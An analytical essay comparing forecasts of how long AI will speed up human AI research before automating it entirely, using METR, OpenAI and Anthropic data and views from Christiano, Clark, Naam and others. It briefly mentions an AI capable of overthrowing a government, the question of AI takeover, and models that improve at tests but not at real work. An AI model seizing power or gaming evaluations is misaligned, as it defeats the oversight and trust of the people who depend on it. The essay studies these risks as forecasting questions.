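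### Objections to a date in 2027

Zvi thinks the authors revised their forecast in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can produce very different dates.

Others object to the quality of the evidence. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a sceptic complains that METR's report "is missing too much" because Anthropic redacted the most important parts. Even Cotra, who works at METR and found the report alarming, told readers the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

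A more specific objection is that the AI Futures Model has AI's research taste improve at a single rate, although some kinds of taste are easier to train than others. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) distinguishes predicting which small experiments will work at full scale from judging whether an improved score means a better model. A lab can check the prediction by running the full-scale experiment. The judgment is harder to check because people may need months of real use to notice that a model has become better at tests but not at much else.

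In ronbodkin's model, AI can match top experts at nearly everything in June 2027 if both abilities improve by 3 standard deviations a year, but not until February 2029 if the harder one improves by only 0.5. This twenty-month difference comes from one parameter that nobody has measured. The 0.5 is a guess, and ronbodkin built the model with help from an AI, so the 2029 date deserves no special confidence. The distinction between the two abilities is still sound, because benchmarks such as TasteVal mostly test judgement that can be scored.

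Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of tasks AI can complete in real workplaces. OpenAI has published some of the best evidence for this. From March to October 2026, its agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

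People can read these figures very differently depending on the success rate they use. As a rough calculation, fitting a logistic curve to the two groups of tasks gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, nearly as fast as the trend on METR's tasks, but from a far lower level. On the same curves, the 80% horizon barely grew, from 13 minutes to 16. Naam similarly found that OpenAI's 80% horizon had fallen further behind the forecasts. The 80% figures are shaky because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones in the data, and OpenAI's researchers may have been giving agents harder work over time.

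This objection is most damaging to forecasts that rely on time horizons. The November update mostly doesn't use them, and it concerns OpenAI, while METR studied Anthropic. Still, if the best agents fail on more than half of tasks that take a person an afternoon, it is hard to believe that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive by February 2027.

When AI will automate research is also a separate question from how fast progress will go afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved his dates for full automation much earlier, but only moderately raised his estimate that automated research would then keep accelerating with the same chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the current acceleration compounds, but called this a naive extrapolation.

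### The interval in each model

Forecasters usually publish dates for milestones rather than the length of the centaur phase. The next table therefore calculates each interval from forecast dates, starting at an uplift of 2x. For the November forecasts, Greenblatt's exponent converts progress speed-ups of 1.2x in May and 1.7x in November to labour uplifts of about 1.4x and 2.6x. Interpolating between these puts 2x in September 2026.

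| Model | From | To | Interval | Most important parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's simple model | 2x coding, August 2026 | Automated Coder, May 2028 | 21 months | Doubling time of uplift minus one |
| Kokotajlo's August forecast | 2x coding, August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, end of 2028 | 28 months | Doubling time of uplift minus one |
| Kwa's model | 2x labour, August 2026 | 99% automation, 2032 | About 6 years | Capability needed for each step in automation (1/v) |
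| November taste extrapolation | 2x labour, September 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, July to September 2027 | 10 to 12 months | Rate at which research taste improves |
| November filtered model | 2x labour, September 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, February 2027 | 5 months | AI's research taste in September 2026 |
| ronbodkin's variant | 2x labour, September 2026 | AI matching top experts, February 2029 | 29 months | Growth of taste that is hard to check |

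Some milestones are more demanding than others. People would still choose and interpret experiments after an Automated Coder arrives. Kwa's model never reaches full autonomy, so the interval is finite only if 99% counts as full autonomy. Matching top experts at nearly everything is harder than automating AI research, so ronbodkin's model would presumably reach research autonomy somewhat before it reaches that milestone. A Superhuman AI Researcher only needs to beat the best human researchers working without AI, so people might still be able to contribute after it arrives.

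The interval also depends on which uplift milestone is used. A progress multiplier of 3 requires a labour uplift of about 7.4x. If uplift continued to grow as it did between May and November, Anthropic would reach that level around May 2027, only two to four months before the dates from the taste extrapolation. In the filtered model, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives before then. With the middle values of Kwa's automation curve and Greenblatt's exponent, the multiplier reaches 3 in about September 2028, nearly four years before 99% automation. The two camps' disagreement about the centaur phase is therefore mostly about how much AI's capabilities and taste must still improve after it is already very useful.

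The shortest and longest intervals in the table deserve little weight. The five-month interval depends on a few unusual simulations and on the assumption that AI had a median researcher's taste in September. The six-year interval uses inputs that predate METR's assessment and now seem to understate the pace of progress. A range of one to three years from 2x labour uplift to a Superhuman AI Researcher covers most of the remaining estimates, provided nobody deliberately slows development and scarce computing power doesn't stop the acceleration.

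### Errors that change the answer

Treating coding uplift as research uplift overstates both the pace of progress and the length of the centaur phase. Applying Greenblatt's exponent directly to an Automated Coder's 20x coding uplift makes progress 5.2 times as fast, but if coding is half of research labour, the figure is about 2.3. The same mistake dates the start of the centaur phase too early. Under the same assumption about coding's share, the Cobb-Douglas formula requires a 4x coding uplift to double research labour, and Kokotajlo's trend reaches 4x about eight months after 2x. The interval from a doubling of research labour to the Automated Coder is then 13 months instead of 21.

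Forecasters also fit trends to very few points. Labour uplifts of 1.4x in May and 2.6x in November imply that uplift minus one doubles every 2.9 months. If AI had sped up progress 1.1-fold in May instead of 1.2-fold, the doubling time would be 1.9 months, and labour uplift would reach 20x in June 2027. If the true figure was 1.3-fold, the doubling time would be 4.3 months, and uplift would reach 20x in February 2028. Nobody can measure the pace of progress precisely enough to distinguish these cases.

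A trend from a few points can still be right. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR noticed a possible speed-up in 2024 from only six data points, when its main estimate was a doubling every seven months. METR's later update, with more long tasks, supported the faster trend. Forecasters should therefore use such trends but give them wide ranges, and calculate how far the date moves when they drop or change one point.

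The third mistake is to count the same data more than once. Nearly all of the six methods in the November update depend on Anthropic's internal data, directly or through METR's assessment, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. If METR's 1.9x proved too high, most of the November dates would move later together. Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model and took many of his inputs from other forecasters, so agreement between the two models would be only weak confirmation. Before averaging forecasts, it helps to write down the original measurement behind each one and group those that share it.

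## Comparing the result with published forecasts and their record

The extrapolations imply a gap of one to three years between a doubling of research labour and a Superhuman AI Researcher. Some other forecasters expect a gap of only a few months, while others expect humans and AI to keep doing research together with no obvious end. Some of these forecasters were debating the question long before AI was much use to researchers, and we can now check a few of their predictions.

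### The dispute before AI was much help

The best-known case for a gradual transition is *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms research, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already helps a lot, because many people are trying and even the worse version is worth money. He expected a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so he expected AI to change the economy enormously before it surpassed people. That implies a centaur phase of several years with large uplift.

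Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected a much more abrupt change. He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which stays small until each splitting atom sets off, on average, more than one other, and then grows rapidly. He also pointed out that human brains are similar to chimpanzee brains, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. If he is right, uplift stays modest until AI can improve itself, and the centaur phase ends almost as soon as it becomes impressive. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for technology, so the jump from chimpanzees to humans is a poor guide to a field where people work on the goal directly.

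In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction they disagreed about. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. This counts in Yudkowsky's favour, but only by a factor of about two, and the question was about how fast AI improves at maths rather than whether it improves in jumps.

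Christiano was right that AI would help a lot with research before it could do all of it, since METR found that Anthropic had sped up considerably while people still directed the work. His forecast that world output would double over four years before it doubled in one looks less accurate. Output grows by about 3% a year, and if AI overtakes people at almost everything within a year or two, as he now thinks possible, there won't be time for a four-year doubling first. A transition that takes only eighteen months can still be gradual, in that each model is only somewhat better than the last.

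In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson estimated the length of takeoff, which he defined as the time between AI being able to do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and being able to do all of it. The length depends on how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of the work than to do 20% of it, and on how quickly companies can supply that compute. For example, if AI needs 10,000 times as much (an invented figure) and effective compute grows 13-fold a year, takeoff lasts 3.6 years, or half that if AI's help doubles the pace. Davidson's median estimate was about three years.

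Davidson's starting point, an AI that does 20% of the work, comes before a 2x uplift, because by Amdahl's law it gives an uplift of only 1.25x. With the task spread implied by Kokotajlo's estimate for coding, and progress at 15 points a year, getting from 20% to the 50% needed for a 2x uplift takes about ten months. Three years from Davidson's starting point is therefore a little over two years from a 2x uplift, within the one-to-three-year range. The agreement is loose, because his forecast covered the whole economy and AI companies have more reason to automate their own research than most other work.

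### Forecasters who expect a short interval

In *Import AI 455* (May 2026), Clark put the chance of "no-human-involved" AI research by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He gave 30% for 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). If he meant by the end of 2027, then using the 60% figure, the chance of it happening in 2028 if it hadn't happened already works out to about 43%.

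Clark's case rests on benchmarks that resemble parts of a researcher's job. In one Anthropic test, a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model on an ordinary processor as much as possible. The average speed-up rose from 2.9x in May 2025 to 52x in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. On PostTrainBench, where models fine-tune small open models, the best scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions made by professional researchers.

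Clark had much less evidence that AI could supply new ideas. Mathematicians had tried a Gemini model on about 700 open problems left by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered interesting. Clark noted that AI often contributed to science by working with people "in a centaur configuration". He thinks even an uncreative AI could keep improving itself, though more slowly than one with original ideas. In that case, AI research would be fully autonomous but only modestly faster.

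By October, Clark (2026) had moved his forecast forward. He wrote in *Import AI 476*, as quoted in NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), that he now thought full recursive self-improvement more likely to "become possible in 2027" than in 2028, the year he had previously favoured. His reasons were a run of creative-looking results in mathematics and TasteVal, the test in which models design experiments.

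TasteVal is weaker support than it looks because, as NDTV points out, it doesn't test the choice of problem, and because Jaffe and Sherburn found faster progress only in the use of computing power, not in the final results. Clark's update therefore has to rest mostly on the maths, and he gave no new probability that would show how large the update was. The same issue of his newsletter also shows how uneven AI's skills are. On questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books, GPT-6 Astra got 53.6% right and people got 93.1%.

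Christiano is now one of the most prominent people expecting a short interval. In November, in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) predicted much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research. According to Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Patel summarised Christiano's view as a one-in-three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself. His figures are judgements, since he said in the lectures that there was no quantitative model or comparable past event for deriving a probability of AI takeover.

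Christiano argues mainly from mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his claim that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had. He then asked what would happen if machine learning sped up similarly. He accepts that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power, but it also gets far more money and attention.

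Because of the concession about computing power, the analogy with mathematics is better evidence that autonomy could come soon than that an explosion would follow. An AI working on mathematics can try thousands of approaches without waiting for an experiment, and software can check a formal proof. If labour and chips are poor substitutes for each other, even unlimited research labour might only double the pace of AI progress. A surge like the one in mathematics could then automate AI research without making it much faster. Money helps only if it buys chips, which take time to make and install.

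These forecasts are less independent than the number of forecasters suggests. Mother Jones describes the people most worried about AI as a small world, giving the example that Christiano and METR's Ajeya Cotra are married. Most of the forecasters were also reacting to the same METR report. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, quoted by Zvi, adds a little independent evidence because it uses Anthropic's automation ratings instead. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year, although a person would still supervise Claude when it is "leading".

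### Forecasters who expect a long one

Naam contrasts benchmarks with the messier work inside AI companies, and thinks the feedback from AI to AI research is much weaker than these forecasts assume. If this feedback were strong, OpenAI's agents should be catching up with the forecasts in the tasks they can finish reliably, but they are falling further behind.

Naam's figures are compatible with the acceleration METR found. The two studied different companies, and reliability matters more for autonomy than for uplift. An agent that succeeds half the time is very useful to a researcher who can spot and discard its failures, but it can't replace her. If both are right, together they would describe a long centaur phase, in which AI speeds up researchers without replacing them.

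Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) includes a similar scenario, in which AI's gains compound from model to model while people continue to set the direction. Progress could then be very fast. If setting direction were 2% of research labour and AI did everything else instantly, labour uplift would be 50x, and progress would be about 8.6 times as fast using Greenblatt's exponent. How long such a phase lasts depends on when AI learns to choose directions as well as people do, which can't be determined from a scenario.

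The best evidence that this skill lags comes from Anthropic's benchmark for judging research proposals. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced safety researchers score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The benchmark keeps the 92 pairs where the researchers felt strongly about which proposal was better. Another human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answer about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, a little over a third of the way from guessing, at 50%, to a human researcher. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so the model may be barely better than guessing or close to human.

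Some sceptics doubt that current methods can produce a researcher. One commenter, who uses AI at work every day, said he saw nothing like the progress Patel had described in an essay. Patel (2026) partly agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive than their test scores suggest. Yet he expects superintelligence by 2030. He thinks the gap is a reason to expect a delay of a few years, and that anyone who expects a much longer delay needs to explain why heavily funded companies won't close the gap.

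The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes the most developed case for a lasting partnership in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers published by AI as Normal Technology. He expects AI to amplify people's abilities, and calls the result "co-superintelligence". He argues that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, so researchers should build skills that complement AI, such as taste and judgement. This is sensible career advice in most scenarios, but the forecast has a large exception. Narayanan says his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, and people who expect a short centaur phase are predicting such a discontinuity.

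### What wider groups expect

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 experts, who had experience in AI or in forecasting it, and 10 superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. The participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

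Participants then said how hypothetical results would change these answers. Assuming AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' changed only slightly, to 20.5%, which removed most of the disagreement between the groups. Assuming AI beat people at day-long tasks made little difference, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

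A third condition, that a panel of experts agrees AI could replace human researchers, bears directly on whether uplift or autonomy comes first. If it were met, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical. The sceptics evidently thought it quite possible that AI would take over the research without tripling its pace. Scarce computing power would have this effect, with autonomy arriving before a threefold acceleration.

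With so few participants, one person changing their mind can move a median. The answers also predate most of the relevant evidence. For the event to happen now, the pace would have to average three times the old one through 2027 and 2028, for example by rising steadily from two to four times. METR's estimate for Anthropic is already 1.9x, although it compares benchmark scores with a later period. The 8% therefore looks too low, and 20% probably does too.

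Larger groups have mostly agreed on the direction but not the dates. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviewees broadly expected AI to go gradually from assistant to autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more doubtful of explosive growth than people at frontier companies. Company researchers have seen better internal tools, but they also have more incentive to believe in them. The workshop that Toner and colleagues reported on produced no common forecast either. According to Mother Jones, even most people who work on catastrophic risks from AI expect the extreme ones in a few years rather than a few months.

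### Where the forecasts part ways

Most of these disagreements come down to one of four inputs.

| Input | Reason to expect a short interval | Reason to expect a long one |
|---|---|---|
| Spread in task difficulty | Clark: research is mostly engineering, which AI already does well | Naam: real tasks are much messier than benchmarks |
| Research taste | Clark: TasteVal suggests fast improvement | Baig and colleagues: models judge proposals worse than researchers do |
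| Computing power | Christiano: machine learning may go the way of mathematics | Forethought: some ideas only pay off in large experiments |
| Definition of autonomy | Clark: AI could plausibly build its own successor | Anthropic's scenario: people still set the direction |

The first two inputs overlap, since choosing what to study, which takes research taste, is probably the hardest task on the list. If taste improves quickly, the tasks differ less in difficulty than they seem to. Someone who expects a short interval between uplift and full autonomy because AI is good at engineering still has to explain why taste would follow soon. Clark's argument is weakest on this point, and new evidence about it would probably change the most minds.

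Computing power affects how much research accelerates more than it affects whether humans or AIs do the work. In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and James Tillman discuss how breakthroughs such as the transformer show their advantage only at large scale. Even a large number of automated researchers could miss the next such idea if they had little computing power for experiments. But they could still do everything human researchers do with the same computing power, so a forecaster can accept this limit on acceleration and still expect autonomy soon.

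People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether full autonomy has arrived, depending on what they count as research. Suppose that in 2028 a lab's AI designs and trains a better successor whenever somebody asks, and people decide what the successor should be good at. This would meet Clark's milestone, but someone who counts that decision as part of research would say the centaur phase is still going on. The disagreement can be settled by asking whether the research would go worse if the AI made the decision too. If it wouldn't, the people are there because the company wants them to be, and the lab meets the definition of full autonomy.

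### How earlier forecasts did

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, overestimated early uplift. In its scenario, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. Around the time it came out, METR was running the trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. When the authors graded their 2025 predictions in early 2026, they found that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that uplift was also behind.

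Lifland and colleagues had thought the scenario too fast in February, but by November they calculated that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

The second grade is less certain than the first because it depends on one estimate with a wide range. If progress at Anthropic were really 1.3 times as fast as before, which is METR's lower figure, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would have made progress about 1.24 times as fast. *AI 2027* has a 50% gain in algorithmic progress by early 2026, which makes overall progress about 1.25 times as fast if algorithms supply half of it. On those numbers, reality would be most of a year behind the scenario instead of five months ahead.

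Greenblatt may have erred in the other direction, since he expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Zvi contrasts this with METR's finding of about 2x, but that figure includes the effects of causes other than AI. The progress multiplier of about 1.6x is a fairer comparison, and it puts the gain above 1 at two to four times what Greenblatt expected. However, METR's lower figure gives about 1.2x, which is within his range, so he may turn out to have been right.

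His forecast was two to four times too low, but if the gain doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimates for coding uplift, the forecast was only five to ten months late. Forecasts of exponential growth will often look badly wrong over a single year even when the forecaster had the process roughly right.

The same group has missed in both directions within two years, so its record doesn't show that forecasters always exaggerate or that sceptics are always wrong. One METR report moved the median of Lifland, a careful forecaster, by three years, so a range only a year wide is too narrow, for the new dates as much as the old ones. Vague successes also deserve little credit. One example is OpenAI's announcement of its automated research intern in September 2026, the month it had aimed for.

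### Keeping people in the process on purpose

All of this is about when people are no longer needed for AI research. Companies, governments or voters could keep them involved for much longer, and how they do it affects uplift and autonomy differently.

A pause on training delays autonomy because AI stops getting better at the remaining tasks. Christiano wants to slow down now, until companies have the security and governance to stop later, when stopping would matter more. Such a pause lengthens the centaur phase if researchers can keep using existing models. But if it also covers research on algorithms, as Christiano proposes, people and AI have less to work on together.

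A requirement for human approval can delay research without people, but it doesn't change what AI can do. Suppose an AI could do all of a lab's research from January 2028, but the law requires people to review every new training method until 2030. Autonomy as a capability arrives in 2028, and research without people starts two years later. The rule also limits speed. If the review takes 5% of the labour that research used to need, labour uplift can't exceed 20x, and with Greenblatt's exponent, progress can't be more than about 5.2 times as fast. By then, people might have little to contribute beyond the approval, so this would only look like a centaur phase.

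A policy limiting the pace of AI progress could make autonomy come before acceleration. In *AI #197*, Zvi reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time, which measures how well they predict text, and suggested using it to help pace frontier AI development. If companies agreed to limit how fast this measure improved, they could still automate as much research as they liked. AI might then do all the work while the measured speed-up stayed small.

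Few of these restrictions exist yet. The second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* lists five things Amodei wants from legislation, and Zvi reports that Anthropic has already taken some steps on its own. Anthropic has also promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's, though Mother Jones notes that outside evaluators' access still depends on company policy. Restrictions could also come from workers. Narayanan told his audience that accepting automation without setting boundaries would provoke a stronger political backlash.

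Forecasters should therefore state whether their figures assume that nobody slows down. Two people might both give a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if development goes ahead at full speed. One publishes that figure. The other thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the date past 2027, and publishes 42%. They agree about how fast AI could advance, so any disagreement between them is about politics. The gap between the two figures would probably be larger in practice, because governments are most likely to step in when AI is advancing fastest.

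Lifland and colleagues' forecasts are conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, as is Christiano's view in Patel's summary. The METR pilot's question had no such condition, so a pause would count against a threefold acceleration. Averaging the pilot's 20% with the AI Futures Project's forecasts would therefore mix conditional and unconditional forecasts, even if the milestones were the same. Zvi says a plan should work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027.

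### What should change a forecaster's mind

The next table lists observations that would help distinguish a centaur phase lasting months from one lasting years. The thresholds, apart from the current values, are judgements.

| Observation | Suggests months | Suggests years |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of Anthropic's next few models | At least three times the old trend | Back near the old trend |
| OpenAI agents' unaided success on tasks of four to eight hours (35% in October 2026) | Above 85% by mid-2027 | Below 50% by mid-2027 |
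| Anthropic's research done with no human in the loop (none in August 2026) | More than a few per cent | Still none, though Claude leads most of the rest |
| Agreement with experts about research proposals (60% for Fable 5) | As high as between researchers, about 77% | Still near 60% |
| Open-ended research projects lasting a month | AI does better than people without being given a score | AI does better only when it has a score to raise |
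| Demand for senior researchers | Companies stop hiring them while still expanding research | Their pay keeps rising as AI does more of the work |

The second row should be judged by the trend as well as the level. If OpenAI's success rate keeps improving as it did from March to October, it will reach roughly 70% by June 2027, so a 70% rate by then should not change anyone's forecast. The last row is indirect evidence, but it is hard to fake. While a few tasks still need people, those people become more valuable as the rest of the work gets cheaper, and companies should pay more for them. Once AI can do those tasks too, companies no longer have that reason to pay more.

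Other observations bear on which comes first. If staff become far more productive but model progress stops accelerating, chips are probably the constraint, and autonomy becomes more likely to arrive before a threefold acceleration. If models improve three times as fast while OpenAI's agents still fail at a large share of day-long tasks, uplift will have come first by a wide margin.

Some news deserves almost no weight. Both camps expect more records on benchmarks with clear scores. A company's announcement that it has reached a milestone it defined itself adds little, and so does a well-known person changing their mind about a report the forecaster has already read.

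It helps to decide in advance how much each observation should change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks a centaur phase shorter than two years is as likely as a longer one, and that an 85% success rate by mid-2027 is three times as likely if the phase is short. Seeing that success rate should raise the chance of a short phase from 50% to 75%. If Anthropic's pace then triples as well, the forecaster should update less on that than if it had happened alone, because better agents would be one cause of the tripling.

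Nearly all of these figures come from the companies. The Forethought podcast argues for publishing more of them, because AI companies hold the data that would settle the main questions. If a company stops reporting one of these series, a forecaster should widen the range rather than just extend the old trend, since companies have reasons to stop reporting both when progress is disappointing and when it is alarming.
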